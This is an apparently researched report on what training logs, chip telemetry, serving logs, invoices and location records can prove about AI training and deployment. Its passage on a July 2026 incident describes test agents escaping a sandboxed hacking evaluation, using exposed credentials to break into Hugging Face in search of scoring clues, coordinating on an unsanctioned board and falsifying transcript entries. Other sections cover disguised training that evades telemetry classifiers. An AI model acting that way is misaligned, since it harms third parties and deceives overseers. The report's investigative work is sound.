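Meta's published logbook for OPT-175B (2022) covers the training of a language model with 175 billion parameters on 992 chips over about two months. Hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts, and engineers swapped out more than 100 machines. When the loss began to climb sharply, they went back to earlier saved weights and continued with gentler settings. Staff also noted why the run changed course, which an automatic log often can't show. Their notes show that gaps and repeated steps are normal, so these aren't suspicious on their own.

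The run finished in January 2022. Meta announced the model in May and gave researchers access to the largest version on request. The training record alone would not have shown when the model was released or that access was restricted.

### From training to deployment

A completed run with saved weights proves that the developer had a model it could use, but not that it released the model. The millions of dollars spent on training may make it unlikely that the company left the model unused, but it could be using the model only internally or testing it, or it could have abandoned the model for a better one. OpenAI kept GPT-4 internal for six months before releasing it, and a log from the start of that period would have looked much the same if the company had never released the model.

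A completed training run is weak evidence that a model was released, and a likelihood ratio shows how weak. The ratio is how probable the evidence is if a claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. Suppose every released model comes from a completed run, and nine out of ten unreleased models do too. A completed run is then only about 1.1 times as probable if the developer released the model as if it didn't. An investigator who thought release was 50% likely should now think it about 53% likely.

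The size of the run is weak evidence of whether the model is deployed. A larger run may suggest that the developer hoped for a commercial product, but companies also have reasons to keep their strongest models internal, as the debate at Anthropic and OpenAI shows. A high compute total might therefore make public release less likely in some cases. A notification to the European Commission doesn't prove deployment either, since a provider may have to send one before training starts. It shows that the provider planned a model of a certain size, but the run may later fail.

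Evidence about the cluster is weaker still, because it doesn't establish that any training took place. Suppose a cloud contract shows that the fictional developer reserved its 10,000 chips for 30 days. That is 7.2 million chip-hours, or just over 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation. But the training run lasted less than 18 days and used 6 × 10^24 FLOP. An investigator who treated the whole reservation as training would wrongly conclude that the model exceeded the EU threshold. The reservation proves only how much compute was available, which is why Erben and colleagues describe estimates from cloud providers' data as an upper bound on the size of a customer's training run. Even that bound covers only one provider, and a developer can split its work between several.

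Heim and colleagues are more optimistic. They argue that cloud providers could probably use billing information and basic technical measurements to recognise large-scale training and estimate how much computation it used. However, a provider can't currently verify details such as which training data the customer used without access to the customer's code and data. Even those details wouldn't show who later had access to the model.

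A paid bill for chip-hours proves that a customer paid for computing time, but it usually doesn't show whether that time went to a training run, a failed experiment or a month in which half the chips sat idle. Matching the bill to job-scheduler records can help show what the chips did, but not who benefited from it.

The absence of a large run is equally poor evidence that nothing new was released. Erben and colleagues examined one stage of post-training for Tülu 405B, a model built on Llama 3.1. That stage used about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, compared with about 4 × 10^25 for the original Llama model, yet it raised the average test score from 58.2 to 61.2. A developer could therefore release a noticeably better version without any run that stands out in its cloud bills.

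Training logs are more useful for ruling things out, because a developer can't release a version before its weights exist. In the dispute over whether customers in Germany used the fictional model in March, if the log shows that the job saved the final weights on 20 March, an answer that a customer received on 5 March came from an earlier version or a different model. The regulator would have to look among the checkpoints listed in the log for an earlier one that was good enough to use. If the final weights date from January, the developer can't argue that the model wasn't ready, but the regulator still has to show that someone in Germany used it.

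Some log entries suggest a release. Engineers may, for instance, label a job as a release candidate or convert the final weights into a smaller format that is cheaper to run for many users. These entries are stronger evidence of release than a compute total alone, but developers also cancel releases, and a company with thousands of employees has good reason to make an internal model cheaper to run. To show that the model went into use, an investigator needs records from after the training job ended, starting with what the chips did next.

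## Can machine data show whether chips were training a model or running it?

Researchers can recognise training with few errors by measuring things like the power chips draw and the data they move, at least on machines with up to eight chips. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, built software that labelled 98.2% of its test recordings correctly. These measurements can't prove deployment on their own, because developers also run their models for long periods while they are still building them.

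### Why training and inference look different

In each training step, the chips compute predictions (the forward pass), calculate how to change each weight (the backward pass), and then apply those changes (the optimizer update). The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. Inference uses only forward passes, so it takes about a third as much computation per token as training.

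A busy chip draws a lot of power whether it is training a model or running one. Training doesn't triple the power draw, because the chip gets through fewer tokens. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), a review of how data centres affect power networks, describes the absolute power needs of the two jobs as comparable. The jobs differ more clearly in how power, memory use and network traffic change over time.

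Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) say in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* that the optimizer update is the most recognisable part of training. They expect memory speed to limit this phase, so the current should dip briefly with each update, below its level in the forward and backward passes that come before. During inference, by contrast, the chips first process the whole prompt at once, which keeps their arithmetic units busy, and then write the answer one token at a time, fetching weights from memory for each. Processing the prompt looks much more like training than writing the answer does.

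Training also needs memory for the corrections to each weight and for the values the optimizer stores. Memory use typically climbs at the start of a training run and then levels off, whereas on a chip running a model for users it varies with the number and length of their requests.

Network traffic differs most between training and serving when a job covers many chips. In training, each chip usually works on its own share of the text, and the chips then combine their corrections before starting the next step. Power is high while they compute and falls while they exchange data. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) models this as a cycle that repeats about once a second. In the published measurements behind the model, computing fills 55% to 80% of each cycle, and power drops by about 30% during the exchange. Thousands of chips do this in step, so the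 rhythm can be visible in the power use of a whole building. Ordinary serving has no such rhythm because users send requests at irregular times.

The same synchronisation leaves training clusters with little spare power. One study of cloud data centres, cited in *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026), found that training left about 3% of rated power unused at its peaks, compared with about 21% for inference. In planning a data centre's supply, *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) accordingly treats pre-training as the job that draws the most power.

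A single snapshot of machine data can still make other work look like training. Rahman and Tajdari tested 286 set-ups that involved no training and measured how much arithmetic each did per byte of data it moved. About 35% fell within the range typical of training. To reliably distinguish training a model from running it, software has to examine how the readings change over time.

### From readings to a probability

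Workload classification turns these differences into a label. Rahman and Tajdari's method has five steps:

1. Software reads the chip's built-in sensors once a second. It takes nine readings: processor activity, memory activity, memory in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data entering and leaving the chip through its link to the host computer.
2. The software cuts the readings into short windows. The main results use 30-second windows, with a new one starting every 15 seconds.
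3. It reduces each window to 166 numbers, called features. Most are simple statistics, such as the average and spread of each reading. Others measure repetition or growth, such as whether power rises and falls regularly.
4. The researchers give the classifier windows that they have already labelled, and it finds combinations of features that separate the labels. They chose a random forest, a collection of 400 decision trees that each sort windows by a series of yes-or-no tests.
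5. For a new window, the classifier combines the trees' outputs into a probability that the chip was training. If the probability is above a chosen threshold, the window gets the label "training".

The fictional pre-training run, for example, took a step every 2.4 seconds, so a 30-second window would cover about twelve steps. Readings five seconds apart would tend to match because five seconds is close to two steps, and one of the classifier's features measures this similarity. None of the nine readings contains the model's weights, training text or answers, so a cloud company could collect them without looking at a customer's data.

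The threshold is a policy choice. A regulator searching for secret training might set it low and accept more false alarms, while a cloud company might set it high to avoid wrongly accusing customers.

### What the experiments found

Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs on nine Nvidia chip models, from a laptop chip to the B200 data-centre chip. The recordings cover about 117 chip-hours. Of the runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as scientific computing, cryptocurrency mining and video rendering. The paper reports 162 distinct workloads, but the categories in its table add up to 149.

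The researchers split the data so that windows from one run never appeared in both the training and test sets. This keeps the classifier from scoring well by recognising runs it was trained on.

| Measure | Result | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 98.21% | Share of all windows with the right label |
| Recall | 98.90% | Share of training windows labelled "training" |
| Specificity | 96.94% | Share of other windows labelled "not training" |
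| False-positive rate | 3.06% | Share of other windows wrongly labelled "training" |
| Precision | 97.39% | Share of "training" labels that were right |

The paper presents these as results for ordinary jobs, but according to a footnote they cover 1,396 of the 1,404 runs, so they must include nearly all of the 421 training runs that the researchers had disguised. When the researchers trained the classifier only on undisguised jobs and tested it on a kind of job they had left out, its average accuracy was 97.6%.

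The classifier also worked on chip models that were missing from its training data. When the researchers left out one model at a time, accuracy on the missing model was 100% for eight of the nine. For the ninth, the B200, the paper's text gives 99.4% and its table gives 99.8%. These scores are higher than the pooled result, probably because they cover only undisguised jobs. The training data could also still include the same jobs running on other chips, which may have helped the classifier. Classifiers trained on a single consumer chip were often less than 50% accurate on data-centre chips, so variety in the training data matters a great deal.

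Deliberately disguised jobs are harder to detect. In the hardest cases, with disguises the classifier had not encountered, it caught between 43% and 87%.

The experiments have several other limits. No machine had more than eight chips, whereas the fictional developer trains on 10,000. The results assume that nobody can falsify the readings, but today's chips would need extra protection to prevent that. The researchers didn't test serving many users at once, which is how publicly deployed models usually run. Neither the list of training jobs nor the appendix includes reinforcement learning, although it is now a large part of how developers build models.

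An older, often-cited figure of 95% accuracy measures how well a classifier could tell one type of AI model from another during training. It comes from *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques* (Weiss, McDonald and colleagues, 2022), which used seven sensor readings from 3,430 jobs on a computing cluster at MIT. Ansari describes the result as accuracy in identifying AI training, but *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (2022) says that the labelled jobs were all AI training jobs. Heim and colleagues report the figure correctly and warn that real data centres have more varied hardware and software than the experiments did, and that even a 5% error rate may be too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

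Newer experiments partly support Rahman and Tajdari's result. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the power cables of a single H200 chip and made 930 five-second recordings. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy on language models that were not in its training data. The inference recordings covered only forward passes over existing text, not the generation of answers.

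Kimpson (2026, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*) tested Gargiulo and Kulp's published classifiers on new recordings from the same type of chip and probe. One classifier labelled every window of prompt processing as training. The other made that mistake in only 2.4% of windows, but it missed one disguised training run completely. A classifier that is highly accurate in one laboratory may therefore be less accurate in another, even on similar equipment.

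Kimpson also measured false alarms over time, which matters for continuous monitoring. A classifier fitted to Kimpson's own recordings raised three false alarms in just under half an hour while a model was writing answers, or about six an hour. The recording is too short to estimate the rate precisely, but a large cluster would need a far lower one. Even one false alarm per chip per day would give the fictional developer 10,000 a day.

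A different method raised no false alarms in the same half hour. Kimpson recorded what the chip's permitted jobs looked like and flagged anything that didn't resemble them. This suits an investigator who wants to check a developer's account of what its chips were doing, but an alarm shows only that the chip did something other than its permitted jobs, not that it trained a model. The method also flagged a run that calculated weight updates and then discarded them all. The recordings have to cover several days. In a smaller check that used about four minutes of one run as the reference, the method wrongly flagged 29% of the same job's windows on other days.

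There is much less evidence from large clusters. Kimpson and colleagues detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from a building's total power use, with a 1% false-alarm rate, but they used only simulated data because, they explain, measurements from real facilities are proprietary. The Shanghai AI Lab has released records of 880,000 jobs from 2023, covering pre-training, fine-tuning and inference, which could supply labelled examples for a larger test. Until someone runs that test, Rahman and Tajdari's error rates are a reasonable starting point for a single machine, but only a guess for a cluster of thousands.

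### How much a "training" label proves

Rahman and Tajdari's classifier labels 98.90% of training windows as "training", but also 3.06% of other windows. The label is therefore about 32 times as likely if the chip was training as if it wasn't (the likelihood ratio, 0.989 / 0.0306). This is strong evidence, but how confident an investigator should be that the chip was training also depends on the base rate, which is how common training was overall.

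Suppose a cloud company checks 10,000 windows and only 1% of them come from training. The classifier flags about 99 of the 100 training windows, but it also wrongly flags about 303 of the other 9,900. Only about 25% of the 402 flagged windows come from training.

| Share of windows that come from training | Chance that a "training" label is right | Chance that a "not training" label is wrong |
|---|---|---|
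| 0.1% | 3% | About 0.001% |
| 1% | 25% | About 0.01% |
| 10% | 78% | About 0.1% |
| 50% | 97% | About 1% |

The published precision of 97.39% belongs near the bottom of this table because the published rates imply that about 54% of the test windows came from training. A cloud company whose customers mostly run inference could expect a much smaller share of its training flags to be correct.

In a legal dispute, the investigator usually has other evidence about what a chip was doing. If contracts, job names and the cluster's size suggest a 50% chance that it was training a model, a "training" label raises the probability to about 97%. The investigator should say where the 50% came from, because the same label would give a much lower probability if the starting figure were 1%.

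The published rates are also for 30-second windows, not whole runs. A chip produces 2,880 such windows a day if they don't overlap. At a false-positive rate of 3.06%, a chip that did no training would get about 88 "training" labels a day. One such label in a day is therefore very weak evidence of training, but thousands in a row are much stronger evidence.

The ratio of 32 shouldn't be multiplied by itself for each new window, however, because windows from the same run aren't independent. Two independent labels would give a combined ratio of about 1,000, but if a program resembles training, the classifier is likely to mislabel it repeatedly. Kimpson's prompt-processing job is the clearest example. The classifier that got it wrong did so in every window, so another month of readings wouldn't have helped.

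Kimpson and colleagues reduce false alarms by judging a whole day at once. In their simulation, a 1% false-alarm rate for each five-minute window would give about three false alarms a day. They instead combined the results from successive windows and raised an alarm only when the total evidence was strong enough, which produced three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days without a large training run. They warn that errors at a real facility could be more correlated, so its operator would have to calibrate the method on its own data.

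The 3.06% error rate also depends on the mix of other jobs. It is an average over everything in Rahman and Tajdari's collection that wasn't training, including idle chips and video rendering. The rate may be much higher if the question is whether a chip was training or processing long prompts. An investigator would want a test on the specific jobs that each side says the chip was running.

### Inference that is not deployment

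Someone trying to prove deployment is more likely to rely on a "not training" result, which is about 88 times as probable when the chip wasn't training as when it was. But the chip could have been idle or rendering video, so they first have to establish that it was running a model. Even then, it may have been running the model for the developer's own training software.

Reinforcement learning is the most important example. The chips update the weights after each batch of scored answers, and the updated model then writes the next batch. Writing the answers is inference, and it often takes most of the time. *Seer* (Qin, He and colleagues, 2025) measured three reinforcement-learning jobs and found that writing the answers took between 63% and 87% of the time. The highest figure was for Kimi-K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Its weight updates took 10% of the time, and copying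 the new weights to the machines that wrote the answers took the remaining 3%.

Other measurements are similar. In *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), writing answers took about 81% of each step for a smaller model and 87% for a larger one. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies with figures from about 70% to over 90%, and reports 49% and 58% in its own tests, where the answers were shorter.

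Suppose the fictional developer runs reinforcement learning on all 10,000 chips for ten days, which is 2.4 million chip-hours. If writing answers takes 87% of that time, the chips spend about 2.1 million chip-hours on inference even though no one has used the model. That is half as many chip-hours as the entire pre-training run.

A classifier could label every window correctly and still mislead the investigator. In the smaller *CantoneseLLM v2* job, a typical training step took 462 seconds, and the model spent the first 373 writing answers. A correct classifier would label this as about twelve 30-second windows of inference in a row, followed by about three of other work. An investigator who read only the first twelve would conclude that the chips were running a finished model.

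According to Gholipour and colleagues, reinforcement learning and public services also often generate answers with the same software, such as vLLM and SGLang. *SortedRL* (2026) notes that memory speed limits answer generation in both cases.

A better classifier might still use timing to distinguish reinforcement learning from serving users. Gholipour and colleagues explain that a training job has its whole batch of tasks at the start, whereas users' requests arrive one by one. In training, the chips often have to wait for the longest answers to finish before they can update the weights. In one of Qin and colleagues' jobs, this final stretch took nearly half of the time spent generating answers. Activity that starts all at once, slowly tails off and then pauses for an update would suggest reinforcement learning.

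Newer systems make this pattern less reliable. Some use separate groups of chips for writing answers and updating weights, so the chips writing answers can run without pausing. Gholipour and colleagues also describe ROSE, a system that borrows idle chips from a pool that serves users. A chip in that pool could serve users in the afternoon and produce training data at night, and its readings would be much the same.

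Developers also run inference for purposes other than deployment, including generating synthetic data and testing models before release. Kimpson and colleagues point out that bulk testing can have a regular rhythm like that of training, so a classifier might mislabel it as training.

*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) therefore separates inference at deployment from inference during training. The table shows why it is hard to tell them apart from chip readings alone.

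| Activity | What the chips mostly do | Who uses the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Training | Nobody |
| Reinforcement learning | Inference, with regular weight updates | Training software |
| Writing synthetic data | Inference | A later training job |
| Testing before release | Inference | Testers or test software |
| Internal deployment | Inference | Staff |
| External deployment | Inference | Customers, partners or the public |

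Long periods of inference are therefore weak evidence that a model was deployed. Suppose every deployed model produces a month of steady inference, and so do eight in ten models still in development. The likelihood ratio is then only 1.25. An investigator who thought deployment was 50% likely before seeing such a month should raise that estimate to about 56%, however accurate the classifier was.

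In the dispute over customers in Germany, suppose telemetry shows that 500 of the developer's chips ran inference throughout March. This would contradict a claim that those chips were only pre-training a model, but not the developer's actual defence that the model was an internal prototype, because testing or reinforcement learning could have involved just as much inference.

To decide between these explanations, the investigator has to find out where the answers went. If the job-scheduler record assigns the chips to a reinforcement-learning job, and the training-run log shows a weight update after each batch of answers, the inference was probably part of training. If the answers went to user accounts, the serving log should list those accounts, and the investigator can start identifying who used them.

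## Can records show whether a model's users were staff or outsiders?

A serving log shows that an account sent a request to a model, but not who was using the account. An investigator who can match the account to a contract, invoice or staff list can usually tell whether the user was an employee or an outsider. Without such a match, the amount of traffic is a much less reliable guide than it once was, though it used to be a reasonable one, because AI agents working for staff can now generate as much traffic as a public product. An AI agent is a program in which a model works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser.

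### One request, from key to invoice

Suppose an insurer in Berlin uses the fictional developer's model to summarise claims. The insurer has an account, and the developer has given it an access key, a long secret code that the insurer's software sends with every request. At 10:14 on 5 March, the software sends a claim of 3,000 tokens. A typical serving system handles it in four steps:

1. The gateway, a server that receives all requests, checks the key, finds the account it belongs to and confirms that the account may use the model.
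2. The gateway chooses a model version. Customers often ask for a model by a general name, so the gateway's entry may be the only record of the exact version that answered.
3. The model writes a summary of 500 tokens. The serving software records the time, a request number and both token counts.
4. At the end of the month, the billing software adds up the account's tokens and issues an invoice, which the insurer pays.

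| Record | What it links the request to | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Access key | An account | Whether someone else had a copy of the key |
| Account registration | The name and company the customer entered | Whether those details are true |
| Gateway entry | A model version, a time and a network address | Who was at that address |
| Token count | An amount of text | Who read the answer |
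| Invoice and payment | The company that paid | Which of its employees or customers used the model |
| Contract | The company entitled to the service | Whether it ever used the service |

Connecting the request to the insurer takes several of these records. The key leads to the account, the account to the invoice, and the invoice to a payment from a real company's bank. The payment is the strongest link because customers can fake identity details much more easily than billing data, as Heim and colleagues found.

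The invoice covers the whole month, so it can't prove that the insurer used the model on 5 March, and the investigator has to check it against the log. If the invoice charges for 40 million tokens, the log should contain about 11,400 requests of this size from the same account. The token counts usually survive even if the contract requires zero data retention, which means that the developer keeps none of the text.

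An employee's request may pass through the same gateway as an outsider's, but the employee's account belongs to the company's own sign-in system, which links it to a staff record, and nobody outside the company pays for it. A missing invoice doesn't prove that the user was an employee, because developers also give outsiders free accounts and trial credits.

### Direct and indirect evidence

Customer accounts, invoices and contracts are direct evidence of outside use because they name an outsider. They are most useful when combined with log entries, since a contract may describe a service that never started. Log entries alone are also ambiguous, because they may come from an employee testing a customer account.

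Traffic volume, uptime and geographic spread are indirect evidence of outside users, and their value depends on how often staff produce the same patterns. Heavy use overnight and at weekends once suggested customers, since most employees had gone home, but staff can now leave AI agents running at those times. Requests from forty countries may suggest a public product, but they could also come from travelling staff, remote contractors or rented servers. A network address is uncertain evidence even of which country a user is in.

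The number of accounts is more useful. If 50,000 accounts used a model in March and the developer has 2,000 staff, most of the accounts probably belonged to outsiders. The investigator would still have to rule out that each of the developer's AI agents had its own account.

### What five trillion tokens a month can prove

Suppose the fictional developer's model processed 5 trillion tokens in March, and the developer says that only its 2,000 staff used it. That is 2.5 billion tokens per employee, about 800 times the roughly 3 million tokens someone could read in a full working month at 250 words a minute. A few years ago, an investigator could reasonably have concluded that the model had outside users.

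That conclusion relied on people reading most of what the model wrote, which they no longer do at AI companies. Claude now writes over 90% of the code at Anthropic. According to Infobae, the company reported in an October 2026 securities filing that each engineer was contributing over 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic also estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision.

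Agents use a lot of tokens because they repeatedly read files, try things and check the results. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, covers about 1,300 transcripts of agents that OpenAI was testing. Most were very long, often many millions of tokens. If each task took 5 million tokens, 2.5 billion tokens a month would cover 500 tasks, or about 24 per working day, which an engineer directing several agents at once could plausibly reach. The 5 million is only an assumption, and the agents METR studied may have run for longer than most.

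METR's own work is an even clearer example. Three outside investigators used AI agents to read the transcripts, and OpenAI eventually let them process up to 400 million tokens a minute. At that rate, three people could process 5 trillion tokens in under nine days. They may have used far less, but OpenAI evidently considered the limit sensible for such a small team.

Automated testing can account for large volumes too. A test with 20,000 agents at 5 million tokens each would use 100 billion tokens, so fifty such tests would account for all 5 trillion. The fictional developer also has enough chips, since at two operations per parameter per token, the month's traffic takes about 10^24 FLOP, a sixth of the compute used in the pre-training run.

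The likelihood ratio shows how much the argument has weakened. Suppose half of all companies with a public product of this kind process at least 5 trillion tokens a month. If only one in a hundred companies with purely internal models did so, the ratio would be 50, and an investigator who initially put the chance of outside users at 50% should become about 98% sure of them after seeing that volume. If agents have raised the internal share to one in four, the ratio falls to 2 and the investigator should be only 67% sure.

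Volume is also useless for finding a few outsiders. If ten firms on a free trial used 40 million tokens each, they would account for 0.008% of the traffic, yet they could be enough to make the deployment external.

The total is more useful when the investigator compares it with the usage the developer can explain. If staff accounts and scheduled tests explain 3.5 trillion of 5 trillion tokens, the developer has to account for the other 1.5 trillion. The investigator can ask for the specific log entries behind any unexplained remainder, though the remainder doesn't prove that outsiders used the model.

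### When the line between staff and outsiders is unclear

Even a complete log may not settle the matter, because some users are neither ordinary employees nor ordinary customers.

Contractors often have staff accounts. A contractor who writes code for the developer is in practice working inside the organisation, and their log will look the same as an employee's. If the same person uses the model for another client, the model is serving an outsider. The investigator would need to see the contract and the work itself to tell these uses apart.

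A subsidiary may have its own account, contract and monthly invoice, so its records can look like a customer's. Whether it counts as an outsider depends on whether the law in question treats affiliated companies as one organisation. This can matter because a developer may consist of several legal entities. California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face break-in, for example, names both the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC.

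Outside testers may leave no invoice. METR's investigators worked at OpenAI's premises for six days and used about $400,000 of free credits. For part of the work, OpenAI gave them a version of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model it also sells, without the usual filters against hacking. Someone could easily mistake a log showing an office network address and a zero balance for a record of staff use, but the investigators had external access under Kwon and Casper's definition. California's exclusion for development and evaluation might also not apply, since the investigators mainly used Sol to analyse what other agents had done.

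Restricted partners are easier to classify. The organisations that received Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, through Anthropic's Project Glasswing, were outsiders using it to find and fix weaknesses in their own software. Their use counts as external deployment in the sense used here, and the exclusion in California's law would be hard to invoke. Traffic volume might reveal little about such a small group, but the direct evidence should be unusually good, because each partner is a named organisation that somebody chose to admit. That evidence includes the allow-list of who could use the model and the serving log of who used it. If a partner gets access through a cloud company, that company may hold the part of the log with the partner's name.

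A hidden model behind a public product is harder to spot. When someone types a question into a chat app, the app's server normally passes it to the model using the developer's own account, so the gateway may record millions of customers as one internal user. Suppose the fictional developer sends 1% of its app's questions to an unreleased version to compare the answers. Customers would be using that version without knowing it existed. An investigator would have to prove this by matching the request numbers in the gateway's log with the user accounts in the app's log.

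In distillation, customers never use the larger model. The developer might have an unreleased model write a trillion tokens of text, train a smaller model on that text, and sell only the smaller one. The larger model's log would then list a data-generation job and no customers. The larger model remains internal under the definitions used here, although the public can use some of its abilities through the smaller model. The smaller model's training log should list the data files, and job-scheduler records may show which model wrote them.

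### The Hugging Face break-in

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is a good test of what records can establish about an unreleased model. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in an environment that it intended to keep off the internet. Agents got out, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's systems. METR found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 took part in the attack. They were mainly looking for clues about how the test was scored.

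The tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had launched were all part of its own tests. Indirect evidence alone might have suggested a public product, because there were so many agents and activity on the message board peaked on a Saturday.

Hugging Face's records showed what had happened to its systems but not who was responsible. The company reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events and still didn't know which model was behind them, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Account names would have been misleading because the agents had used real Hugging Face users' exposed credentials.

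The two companies found the connection by comparing records. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, on 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an account with another company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to the break-in. Its investigators had also found the name of one of OpenAI's internal servers and the same outside account. Any one match could have been a coincidence, but the three together were strong evidence that both companies were investigating the same event.

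OpenAI's transcripts then showed which models were involved. Each transcript recorded one agent's reasoning and actions, and OpenAI knew which model had powered that agent. A search for agents that had used the main message board found 1,074 transcripts from an unreleased research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimated that about 95% of the agents in the attack itself ran on the research model and 5% on Sol, though it couldn't rule out a small contribution from other models.

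METR also checked whether the transcripts were complete. Its investigators picked 100 messages from the board at random and searched the transcripts for the action that produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board. This method is useful in any investigation because it tests one set of records against another that the developer didn't select in the same way.

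The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, so METR estimated when each action happened and checked its method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. Many transcripts lacked small parts, and at least 96 contained entries that the agents had falsified. Until early July, many research jobs also shared one credential for the server that supplied their software, so the credential alone couldn't show which agent had done what.

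These gaps hardly affect the conclusion about which models took part, but there is less published evidence about who could use the research model. OpenAI calls it "internal-only" and reports that only a small number of its personnel used it, for internal research. METR repeats OpenAI's statement that the model was not intended for production. METR's remit did not include verifying OpenAI's report, and OpenAI redacted some context about how the model was trained and used.

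OpenAI's description may well be accurate, since it would be odd to give customers a model that the company never meant to release. But that intention doesn't establish who had access. To confirm the description, an investigator would want the serving log for each saved version and a list of the accounts with permission to use it. These records would have to cover every version. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work involving this family of models by 23 July, then found another version with little traffic and shut it down on 29 July.

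The model's name isn't enough to classify a use either. Customers could buy GPT-5.6 Sol while OpenAI's test agents were using it with reduced safeguards. Those test runs weren't external deployment, even though the model was externally deployed. They probably weren't internal deployment also, because Kwon and Casper distinguish internal deployment from development, even if staff were using the research model for real work elsewhere.

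Whether a model has been placed on the market can also depend on related models. On 19 July, agents running on another unreleased model compromised parts of OpenAI's infrastructure. OpenAI says that model is in the same family as its next model, Astra, but had different post-training. If the two share a pre-training run, the European Commission would treat them as one model, so releasing Astra in the Union would place both on the market. OpenAI's description doesn't establish whether they share a pre-training run, but the training logs should.

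### Do outside effects make a use external?

The break-in harmed a company that had never asked to use the model. Some officials describe this as a release. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, a statement announcing that the state had joined 14 others, says OpenAI "released" an experimental model in July. If OpenAI's account is right, the agents reached systems outside OpenAI, but no outsider gained access to the model.

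This distinction matters under laws that depend on access. Hugging Face received commands from the agents but couldn't send the model a request, so the model wasn't available for it to use under California's SB 53. OpenAI also didn't supply Hugging Face with anything that would count as placing a model on the EU market. The effects could still matter in the EU, because Recital 97's exception for purely internal processes doesn't apply if a use affects people's rights.

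An internal model that writes code for a public app or helps set prices can affect millions of people. If such effects counted as external deployment, almost no commercially useful model would be internal, and the term "internal" would no longer indicate who could use a model. It is better to record access and effects separately and let each law attach duties to either.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* of 16 November 2026 takes roughly this approach. It contrasts OpenAI's publicly released models with the experimental ones in the tests, and alleges that the company deliberately left safeguards off the experimental models. It also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safety practices and of testing dangerous models without adequate monitoring.

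According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state relies on its Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, which concerns interference with rights shared by a community or a substantial number of people. Neither claim in itself requires proof that the public could use the model, so the state can accept that the research model was internal and still argue that OpenAI is liable. Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports OpenAI's objection that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. The court has not yet decided the case.

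The AI Kill Switch Act, a federal bill that two members of Congress introduced on 23 July, draws the line differently. It would require developers to report certain serious events, including loss of control, but only if they happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. OpenAI could argue that the break-in was exempt because it began in a structured test. A regulator could reply that the event moved outside the test when the agents reached Hugging Face. The wording allows both readings, so whether the event must be reported could depend more on the purpose of the original job than on the damage.

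For a claim based on effects, the victim's records may matter more than the developer's list of users. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, three days before the alert that led OpenAI to discover its own agents' involvement. This gave regulators an outside signal of the kind that Kwon and Casper warn is missing from internal deployment. But investigators can't count on victims to notice or publicise every case. Xinhua reports the complaint's allegation that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 losses of control over agents in its tests, of which it had made only 27 public.

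## Can records show where a model was trained or used?

Records can often show where a model was trained or used, but an investigator first has to decide which location matters. It could be that of the chips, the staff who operated them, the users, or the customer's headquarters, and all four can be in different countries. Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued over the training of an image generator but dropped that claim near the end of the trial because it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom.

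### Four places and their records

Suppose the fictional developer is headquartered in California and rents its 10,000 chips in Norway. An engineer in Berlin starts the training run. A customer's staff in Singapore later use the model, and the customer's parent company is headquartered in Beijing.

| Place | Records that show it | How they can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Chips (Norway) | Cloud region on the bill, machine identifiers, equipment inventories | The charge may be for storage; operators move and rename machines |
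| Staff (Berlin) | Login addresses, job-scheduler records, staff and travel records | Staff connect through servers in other countries; scheduled jobs start without anyone present |
| Users (Singapore) | Network addresses in the serving log, billing addresses, contracts | Private networks and apps hide the user's own address |
| Customer's headquarters (Beijing) | Company registers, accounts, ownership filings | The account may be in a subsidiary's name; owners change |

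The region on a cloud bill is good evidence of where rented hardware is, but one bill can list several regions. If the developer stores its data in Ireland and trains in Norway, an investigator needs the line that charges for chips. Machine identifiers are more specific, because the data centre's inventory can link each machine name in the training log to a serial number and a building. The investigator needs the inventory from the time of the run, because the operator may have since reused a name for a different machine.

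Even a precise chip location doesn't show where the training data was prepared or where the model was later used. Engineers usually download and sort the data before the run, often on other machines, so the first copy of a photograph may be in a different country from the training chips. Network transfer logs are better evidence of that step. The finished model is also easy to move, since the fictional model's 200 gigabytes of active weights would cross a 10-gigabit-per-second connection in under three minutes. Its training in Norway is therefore weak evidence of where it ran a week later.

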